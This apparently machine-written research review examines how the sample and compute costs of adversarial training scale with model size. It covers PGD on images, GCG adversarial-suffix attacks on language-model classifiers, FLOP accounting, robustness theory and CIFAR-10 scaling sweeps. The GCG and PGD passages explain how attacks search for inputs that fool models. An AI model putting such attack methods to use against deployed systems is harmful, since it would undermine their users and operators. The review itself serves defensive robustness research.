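# Sample and compute efficiency of adversarial training as models grow

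## What adversarial training is and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. Researchers developed it for image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to language models. By 2020, attacks had broken most other published defenses, as Croce and Hein noted in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), and adversarial training was one of the few they had not broken. It takes a lot of compute because finding the altered inputs requires a search against the model itself, and every step of that search means running the model again.

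A larger model may need fewer altered inputs to reach a given level of robustness, but each input takes more compute to produce because a larger model takes more compute to run. Whether larger models reach that level more efficiently therefore depends on whether one counts altered inputs or total compute.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. These limits define the threat model, the set of alterations an attacker can make. For images, the usual threat model caps the change to each pixel, typically at 8/255 of the brightness range, which people rarely notice. In Croce and Hein's formal definition, a classifier $g$ gives every class a score and correctly puts an image $x$ in class $c$. An image $z$ is an adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ if $g$ scores a class other than $c$ highest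 on $z$, the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\epsilon$, and $z$ is a valid image. Because the definition depends on $g$, $z$ may no longer fool the model once its weights change, so the search for adversarial examples has to continue throughout training.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the way a network adds up weighted contributions from many pixels. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels, so the shift grows with $n$ even when the change to each pixel is tiny. Their attack uses the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. It computes the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction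 that raises the loss, all in a single step. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network on both clean and altered images, recomputing the altered ones against the current weights, the error fell to 17.9%.

That was robustness to a one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained on one-step examples had no robustness at all to an attack of several steps. They recast the problem as a min-max objective:

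$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $(x,y)$ for an input and its correct label, $\delta$ for the alteration, $S$ for the threat model, and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses (the outer minimum). If that average were low, the model would be protected against every attack within $S$, whatever algorithm the attacker used.

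Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and PGD-k means PGD with k steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes: ten steps of size $\alpha = 2/255$ under a cap of 8/255. Each step computes

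$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack starts from a random point inside the cap, say 103. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The gradient for this pixel is positive, so the attack raises its brightness to 105. The next step raises it to 107. A third would raise it to 109, which exceeds the cap, so the projection $\mathrm{proj}_S$ brings it back to 108. If the gradient's sign later flips because other pixels have changed, the brightness moves back down. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, and the permitted band is only 16 wide, so any pixel can cross from one edge to the other. After the tenth step, the training algorithm runs the altered image through the network with its original label, computes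 the gradient for the weights, and updates them. It then discards the altered image and starts on a new batch.

Theory and experiment both give some support for training on the examples PGD finds. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, a descent step computed at the inner maximum is also a descent step for the whole min-max problem. Real networks violate the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Much worse alterations could still exist that gradient-based search does not find.

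### From pixels to tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. An attacker can replace a token with another but can't shift it by 2/255. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) most often uses a threat model in which the attacker may append ten tokens to a prompt but change nothing else. For example, a spam filter might receive an ordinary email with ten tokens of gibberish at the end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ such suffixes, far too many to try.

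Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to guide its search of this space. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would raise the loss. The estimate is unreliable because a gradient describes only small changes and replacing a token is a jump, so GCG uses it only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a batch of candidates from the shortlist, each differing from the current suffix in one token, keeps the best, and repeats. Howe and colleagues test 128 candidates in every iteration. The outer half of the min-max problem is unchanged, so the model still trains on the attacked text with the correct label, and the attack is then run again on the updated model.

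### Counting passes

Ordinary training takes one forward pass and one backward pass per example, and each PGD step adds another pair. An example that goes through k attack steps and one weight update therefore needs k + 1 pairs of passes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) both estimate that adversarial training takes k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds this to k times. By either count, training with a single attack step takes much less compute than training with many.

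Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that a computer carries out, gives a finer measure of compute. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass, because it both carries the error signal back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight. An attack on an image needs no gradients for the weights, so each of its backward passes takes about as many FLOPs as one forward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues itemize a ten-step iteration this way. The loss function they use, TRADES, adds a few passes because it penalizes the model both for errors on the clean image and for any difference between its outputs on the clean and attacked images.

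| Part of one training iteration | Cost, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each a forward pass plus a backward pass for the image alone | 20 |
| A forward pass on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison | 1 |
| Forward passes on the clean and the attacked image, for the loss | 2 |
| A backward pass for the weights, over both images | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |
| Ordinary training iteration | 3 |

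The ratio of 27 to 3 gives the ninefold cost that they report, and a software counter of FLOPs gave them the same 27.

By the same count, k-step training with the plain loss takes as much compute as 2k + 3 forward passes. For seven steps, that is 5.7 times the compute of ordinary training, compared with 8 times under the simpler rule. Measured training times fell between the two estimates. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for ordinary training and 5,157 minutes for seven-step PGD, or 6.4 times as long. With two steps, the ratio was 2.5, compared with estimates of 2.3 and 3.

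Studies count compute differently. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts a backward pass as two forward passes. If that rule covers the attack steps too, ten-step training with the plain loss takes eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, against 7.7 times under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule. Within one study, this factor is the same at every model size, so it doesn't affect relative comparisons between sizes, but it does affect comparisons of absolute FLOP totals between papers that use different rules.

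Training compute for language models is counted per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token in a model with N parameters, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many, so training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND for D tokens. This estimate omits a term that grows with the length of the text, but the term is small when the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of that length.

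Howe and colleagues apply this rule to adversarial training and split the total in two:

$$C_{\text{adv}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

The first term covers the search for adversarial examples and the second the weight updates. In Bartoldson and colleagues' image recipe, the attack takes 21 of the 27 passes. With GCG, the attack's share is much larger. If each of the 128 candidates takes a full forward pass, one iteration takes as much compute as about 131 forward passes and a 64-iteration attack as much as about 8,400, while one training step on the finished example takes as much as three. Howe and colleagues train on 1,000 examples, including clean ones, for every 200 they newly attack, but 64-iteration attacks would still take several hundred times as much compute as the updates. Reusing computation for the unchanged part of the prompt shrinks the gap, but the attack still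 accounts for nearly all the compute used to adversarially train a language model with GCG.

In both fields, the compute needed for a pass rises roughly in proportion to N, at least within one family of models. This follows from the 2N rule for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and is an empirical observation for image networks. The smallest network in Debenedetti and colleagues' study has 36 million parameters and needs 10.5 billion FLOPs for a forward pass. The largest has 7.4 times as many parameters (266 million) and needs 7.4 times as many FLOPs (77.6 billion).

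### Three yardsticks

Sample efficiency measures how few adversarial examples, or fixed-size training rounds, a model needs to reach a set level of robustness. Compute efficiency measures how few FLOPs it needs to reach that level, including those used to search for attacks. Relative compute is the compute used for adversarial training divided by the compute used to pretrain the same model. Pretraining is the long first phase of training on general data.

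Howe and colleagues express compute as a fraction of pretraining compute to put all model sizes on one scale, since a fixed number of attack iterations takes more compute on a larger model. Many of their experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models built for this kind of research. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its pretraining compute is $1.8 \times 10^{12} \times N$.

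Suppose that the number of adversarial examples needed to reach the target falls with model size as $N^{-s}$, and that the cost of each one grows as $N$. Then

$$\text{total compute} \;\propto\; N^{-s} \times N \;=\; N^{1-s}$$

Larger models are more sample-efficient for any positive s, but they save compute only if s exceeds 1. At s = 1, the drop in the number of examples exactly offsets the extra compute per pass. When s is between 0 and 1, a larger model needs fewer examples but more FLOPs.

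In a hypothetical case with s = 0.5, one model has 100 million parameters and the other has 10 billion, and both were pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Each adversarial example is 200 tokens long, and finding it and training on it takes as much compute as 1,000 forward passes.

| | 100 million parameters | 10 billion parameters | Large relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples needed | 10,000 | 1,000 | one tenth |
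| FLOPs per example | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 100 times |
| Total adversarial-training compute | $4 \times 10^{17}$ | $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 10 times |
| Pretraining compute | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 100 times |
| Relative compute | 0.22% | 0.022% | one tenth |

The larger model does better on the first and third measures but worse on the second, total compute. To use the same total compute as the smaller model, it would have to reach the target with 100 examples.

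The first and third yardsticks agree when models of every size have the same pretraining data, because pretraining compute then grows as $N$, and dividing $N^{1-s}$ by $N$ gives back $N^{-s}$. In that case, relative compute is sample efficiency in other units and adds no independent evidence. When the pretraining data grows with the model, relative compute can be misleading. In compute-optimal training, parameters and tokens grow together, so pretraining compute rises as $N^2$ and relative compute falls with size even at s = 0, where sample efficiency does not improve. If the larger model in the table had been pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, its relative compute would be 0.00022%, a thousandth of the smaller model's, with no change in its adversarial training.

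This is why two papers can describe the same trend in opposite terms. Howe and colleagues call larger models less compute-efficient because they need more FLOPs. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, compares the compute needed with a budget that grows with the model. If the budget grows as $N$, any compute exponent $s$ clearly below 1 counts as "scaling helps". An $s$ of 0.5 fits both descriptions, and Canale's fit for adversarially trained spam filters puts $s$ between 0 and 1.

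The invented case holds attack strength and input length constant, but both vary in real experiments. Howe and colleagues raise attack strength during training, from 8 GCG iterations to 64, because a hardened model resists weak attacks and learns little from them. They also give larger models fewer rounds, so attack strength rises faster for those models, and the average compute per example depends on how far it has risen when a model reaches the target. If larger models needed attacks whose number of iterations grew as $N^{q}$, total compute would grow as $N^{1+q-s}$, and the break-even point would move from s = 1 to s = 1 + q. Longer prompts increase the compute for every pass, so comparing large models on long documents with small models on short ones would confuse the effect of model size with that of text length.

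### Fixing the target and the test

These measures are meaningful only for a stated level of robustness against a stated attack. Robustness usually improves gradually during training, and the gap between a small and a large model can widen or narrow along the way, so the ratio of their costs may differ from one level of robustness to another. A usable target has to be detailed. Canale's rule requires the share of successful attacks to fall to 10% or less and still be there at the next checkpoint, while accuracy on clean inputs stays within two points of where it began. The fitted exponent changed when Canale chose a different target or a different test attack.

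Comparisons also depend on how robustness is measured. Image researchers mostly report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, which counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy depends on both resistance to attack and accuracy on clean inputs. For example, the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained on film reviews score at least 86.1% and 95.5% on clean text. An attack that flips a tenth of the correct answers in both would leave robust accuracies of about 77% and 86%, so the larger model would look more robust only because it was more accurate on clean text.

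The test attack has to stay the same because a weak one overstates robustness. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Adding steps does not always fix this. Croce and Hein examined one published model whose output scores were so extreme that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the model's decisions, and much of the apparent robustness disappeared. If larger models tended to produce more extreme scores, a naive PGD test would make them appear to reach the target earlier than they did.

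Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, now the standard robustness test for image models. It combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so still works when gradients vanish. Croce and Hein used it to re-evaluate more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two, and more than 10% lower for 13. AutoAttack is slow, so Bartoldson and colleagues fit their scaling curves to results from a 40-step PGD test, which gives accuracies about 1% higher than AutoAttack does.

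For text, a fixed number of GCG iterations serves the same purpose. Howe and colleagues test their checkpoints with up to 128 iterations, twice the number used at the end of training. The same number of iterations takes more FLOPs against a larger model. A test that fixed the attacker's FLOPs instead would allow fewer iterations against the larger model and make it look more robust.

A fixed target is still a problem when models never reach it or start close to it. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, and no number of adversarial examples is enough for such a network. Canale points out that a model that starts closer to an absolute target needs less correction, so a larger model can appear more sample-efficient without learning any more from each example. A target relative to the starting point, such as halving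 the initial failure rate, helps to distinguish a better start from more learning per example.

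## What theory says about model size and the number of examples needed

Robust learning needs a minimum amount of data that depends only on the task, however large the model. Learning theorists call the number of distinct training examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate its sample complexity. Sample efficiency is instead based on the number of adversarial examples, which grows with each pass over the data. Training on 50,000 photographs for 100 passes produces 5 million adversarial examples, but most of the theorems concern the number of photographs.

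### A minimum that holds for every learner

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning in a setting simple enough to solve. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is drawn from a Gaussian centered on $y\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, this noise is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but the coordinates together still identify the class.

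One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner takes $yx$ as its estimate of $\theta$ and labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with that estimate. In this inner product, the signal is about $d$ and the noise is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$. If $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$, the noise is a small fraction of the signal and the error is at most 1%.

Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Averaging the examples still works, but the number $n$ that a learner needs for a low robust error lies between two bounds:

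$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are constants, and the upper bound applies for $\epsilon$ between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$. With fewer examples than the lower bound, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. Ignoring the logarithm, the data needed doubles when the number of dimensions quadruples, and quadruples when $\epsilon$ doubles.

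A larger model cannot get around the lower bound because the proof covers every way of dividing the input space into two regions, regardless of the number of parameters. After $n$ examples, the most a learner can know about $\theta$ is a probability distribution centered on some estimate $\bar z$. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs come from a Gaussian centered on $\bar z$ and new negative ones from a Gaussian centered on $-\bar z$. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from the positives and add it to the negatives. Both classes then have the same distribution, and every classifier gets half of the inputs wrong on average. The coordinates of $\bar z$ are typically about $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$ in size, so only more data can push them past $\epsilon$.

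This minimum assumes a learner that starts with no information about $\theta$. A pretrained model may already have some, so the minimum applies to all the relevant data the model has seen, including pretraining data. Some of the extra data can also be unlabeled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, meaning that the prediction stays the same under attack. Training on unlabeled inputs can reduce the stability part.

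Schmidt and colleagues also found that the type of model matters in a second setting, where every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithm, to withstand even small shifts. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example for any $\epsilon$ below 1, because the rounding undoes the attack. A larger model may or may not learn to do this rounding. On MNIST, a dataset of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness, although the change only lowered the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference.

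Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on real images agree with the theory about data. A large network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. For each amount of data, they plotted the best result over several settings, including model size, so the curves cannot isolate the effect of size. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found settings in which more data lowers a robust model's accuracy on clean inputs.

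### The universal law of robustness

Model size enters through a result about smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how smooth a function with $p$ parameters can be if it fits $n$ noisy examples. (Their $p$ is the $N$ of the compute formulas.) They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. With a small constant, a small alteration can move the output only a little. Their theorem is

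$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, $\gamma$ is how far the mean squared training error falls below $\nu^2$, and $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. Fitting $n$ examples at all takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as $n$ and $d$ grow takes at least on the order of $nd$.

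The theorem has three assumptions. The labels must be partly random, so that a low enough training error means the model has memorized noise. The output must depend smoothly on the weights, which may not be astronomically large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

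for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

To see where $nd$ comes from, take a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of +1 and −1. The function stays near its average on most inputs, so it can't be near +1 on a large share of them and near −1 on another large share. One of those two regions must have probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The function can fit $n$ examples only if a sizable fraction of them fall in that rare region, and the probability of this is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the law rearranged.

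Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to real datasets and called the exercise highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between about $10^6$ and $10^7$. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

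That suggestion depends heavily on the effective dimension, which Bubeck and Sellke took to be about a hundredth of the nominal 200,000. They cite one published estimate of about 40. With 14 million examples, that would give 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that such estimates carry over directly, since data packed into a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions. The uncertainty still spans two orders of magnitude.

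The formula changes for other input distributions. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) replaced isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme values. The original bound then holds as long as $p$, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about $61n$. For much larger models, the guaranteed bound weakens to order $n\sqrt{d}/p$, which lowers the necessary size to order $n\sqrt{d}$. Peter constructs distributions for which this weakening actually occurs when $p$ is extremely large. For inputs assumed only to be bounded, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, and the necessary size falls to order $n$. Nobody knows which of the three formulas fits photographs best. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, $nd$, $n\sqrt{d}$ and $n$ give about 150 million, 3 million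 and 50,000 parameters, ignoring constants.

Two other papers from 2026 extend the law to more kinds of model. One of them, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026), removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Such a network needs about one neuron per training example to be smooth. The limit is still needed for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found some with unbounded weights that violate the law.

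Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, studied classifiers, whose outputs jump between classes and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. They instead measured robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label, and again found that $p$ must be of order $nd$ for this distance to be large. They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of the training set. The average distance rose with width and then leveled off, so until that point, widening the networks increased robustness without more training examples.

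### Why a necessary size does not promise efficiency

The law limits how small a model can be for a given amount of data. Solving for $n$ shows that a model with $p$ parameters and Lipschitz constant $L$ can fit at most about $pL^2/d$ noisy examples, so a model ten times larger can fit ten times as many with the same $L$. The formula does not imply that the larger model needs fewer examples to reach the same robustness on new inputs.

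A smooth fit may not help on new inputs. To show that about $nd$ parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke build a function that puts a small bump of the right height at each training point and equals zero elsewhere. It fits every label and has a modest Lipschitz constant. In high dimensions, though, a new random input almost always falls outside all the bumps, so the function outputs zero regardless of the correct label. Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between their law and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it by bounding the gap between robust training and test error. The bounds depend on $n$, $d$ and the size of the alteration, but not directly on $p$, so they don't show how fast data needs fall as models grow.

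Training may also fail to find a smooth function that the model could represent. Both Peter and von Berg et al. cite a 2023 study by Bombari et al. of two simplified kinds of network. Random-features models, whose first layer stays at its random starting values, were not robust at any size. Neural tangent kernel models, which approximate very wide networks whose weights barely move, became robust once $p$ reached about $nd$.

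Training would be less compute-efficient if it had to follow the law. Compute for one pass over the data grows roughly as $p \times n$. If $p$ has to be $nd$, compute grows as $n^2d$, so doubling the dataset quadruples the compute for each pass, even without counting attack steps.

Larger networks do not seem to need more training examples. Older theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test performance grow steeply with network size. *Concave Certificates* (2026) tested this on MNIST with adversarially trained networks and 1,000 training images, but the gap did not grow steeply as the networks became wider or deeper.

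### Exponential data needs and certified classifiers

In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, robust classification needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary classification. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which the number needed for robustness is exponential in $d$. Every coordinate except the last is randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can always get the label from the last coordinate, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn $\phi$. Since $\phi$ is arbitrary, the label of one combination gives no information about the label of any other.

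With a million training examples and only 27 dimensions, every learner's average robust accuracy is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. The training set covers at most 1.5% of the $2^{26}$ (67 million) combinations, and the learner has to guess the rest. As with the Gaussian bound, this holds for any model size. But the result averages over all possible labeling rules, and real labels follow regularities that a suitable model can exploit.

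Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10. They broke the images down into 3,072 directions and removed the 512 along which the images vary most. The remaining directions hold about 2% of the variance. A standard network trained on them alone classified 85% of test images correctly, while a robust network reached 9%, about chance level.

The experiments on data needs used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose architecture prevents the output from changing by more than the input does. If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, no alteration up to a given size can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with this guarantee, so neither training nor testing requires an attack. The threat model is also much weaker than the usual one for images. It limits the total Euclidean length of the alteration to 36/255, whereas the usual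 one lets every value change by up to 8/255, which in a CIFAR-10 image allows a length about twelve times greater.

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and gave smaller subsets proportionally more passes, which kept total compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Adding compute on a fixed dataset helped much less, and the gains flattened out. The networks had enough capacity to fit their training data. Without the usual random crops and flips, one fitted the training set almost perfectly even for alterations seven times the standard size, but did much worse on test images. This is compatible with the universal law, because that network had roughly 70 million weights, more than the 1.4 million obtained by multiplying 50,000 images by Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 for the effective dimension.

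An experiment by Prach and Lampert suggests that, when data is plentiful, adding more brings its full benefit only if the model grows too. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size on increasingly large samples from a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose at first, but the gains eventually faded. A more carefully designed model from another group, which also used a million generated images, reached 78.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways too, and Prach and Lampert note that the lower quality of generated images may explain part of the fading.

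### Benign overfitting in vision transformers

These networks fitted their training data but did badly on new inputs. Under some conditions, a model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Earlier work had proved that this can occur in adversarially trained linear models and two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a simplified vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The simplified version has one attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each patch, followed by a fixed linear layer.

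In their data, one patch carries a signal vector $\mu$ that depends on the class, and the others contain only Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the length of $\mu$ divided by the typical length of a noise vector. The attacker can move each patch by a distance of up to $\tau$. If $\tau$ is small compared with the signal and the number of training examples is at least of order $1/\mathrm{SNR}^2$, adversarial training drives the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

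$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions per patch. Under somewhat stronger attacks, the attention layer barely learns and weights all patches almost equally, so the transformer behaves like a linear model. The same bound holds, but the number of examples must also grow in inverse proportion to the target training loss. A target of 0.01 raises the requirement by a factor of about 100. Once $\tau$ exceeds the order of the signal's length, there is no guarantee.

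The theorem applies only to enormous models. The width of the attention layer must grow at least as the square of the number of examples $n$, and the patch dimension $d$ must grow as $n^2$ times that width, so $d$ must be at least of order $n^4$. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, that means a width of a million and a trillion dimensions per patch. Zhang and colleagues report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet that match the predicted pattern, but the proof does not cover models anywhere near the size of those they tested.

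In the theorem, once the model is wide enough, extra width improves neither the required number of training examples nor the error bound. The number of adversarial examples generated during training may even rise, because the proof caps the learning rate at a value that shrinks as one over the square root of the width, and the number of training rounds is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Since every round attacks the whole training set, the number of adversarial examples that the theorem guarantees is sufficient grows as the square root of the width. Larger learning rates might work just as well in practice.

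Overfitting can also make models more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang that this happens in linear and neural tangent kernel regression when there is substantial noise.

### What the theorems imply for experiments

Suppose the number of distinct examples needed falls with model size as $N^{-s}$. In tasks like Schmidt and colleagues', the data sets a minimum that no model can go below, so $s$ must shrink toward zero as models approach it. After that, a larger model needs just as many examples, and if the number of passes stays the same, total compute grows in proportion to model size. On a fixed dataset, robust accuracy should therefore improve with model size and then level off, and increasing data and model size together should help more than increasing either alone. Sweeps that fit scaling laws to CIFAR-10 results can test these predictions.

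The minimum number of examples is a weaker guide to the adversarial training of pretrained language models. These models have already seen much of the relevant data, so the question is how many additional adversarial examples they need. A larger pretrained model might need very few without contradicting any of these theorems.

Theory does not determine $s$ for the model sizes that people actually train. The universal law is compatible with $s = 0$, where larger models need as many examples as smaller ones, and with $s > 1$, where they would need fewer examples and less compute. The minimum for distinct data does not narrow the range of $s$, since nobody knows how far above it current models are. The theorems also take the attacker's best alteration as given and do not count the steps needed to find it, so they cannot show whether larger models need longer attacks during training.

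## CIFAR-10 sweeps of model size, data and compute

Two research groups have trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 to measure how robustness changes with scale. Both used WideResNets, a family of image networks named by depth and width. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Both groups trained every network from scratch, so there is no pretraining to compare against, and the only applicable measures of efficiency are the number of adversarial examples and total compute.

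### A sweep over training recipes

Debenedetti and colleagues published the first of these sweeps in 2023. They trained 320 networks in four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also compared the plain adversarial loss with TRADES, tried 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10 attack steps, and trained for either 100 or 400 epochs (passes over the data). Some runs used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and others added a million synthetic ones from a generative model.

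To get a scaling law, they divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, picked the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a curve through the winners:

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit is moderately good (R² = 0.76). Using ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, so a network with 60% robust accuracy would rise to about 61.4%. The published exponent has only two decimals, so the relative gain could be between about 1% and 3.5%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, so that 1.4-point gain would take about nine times the energy.

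This exponent doesn't distinguish between compute used for a larger model, more attack steps or more epochs. To separate these, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its size and training setup. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Without synthetic data, accuracy varied a lot with the loss function and with whether they averaged the weights over training. With synthetic data, those choices mattered less and model size mattered more.

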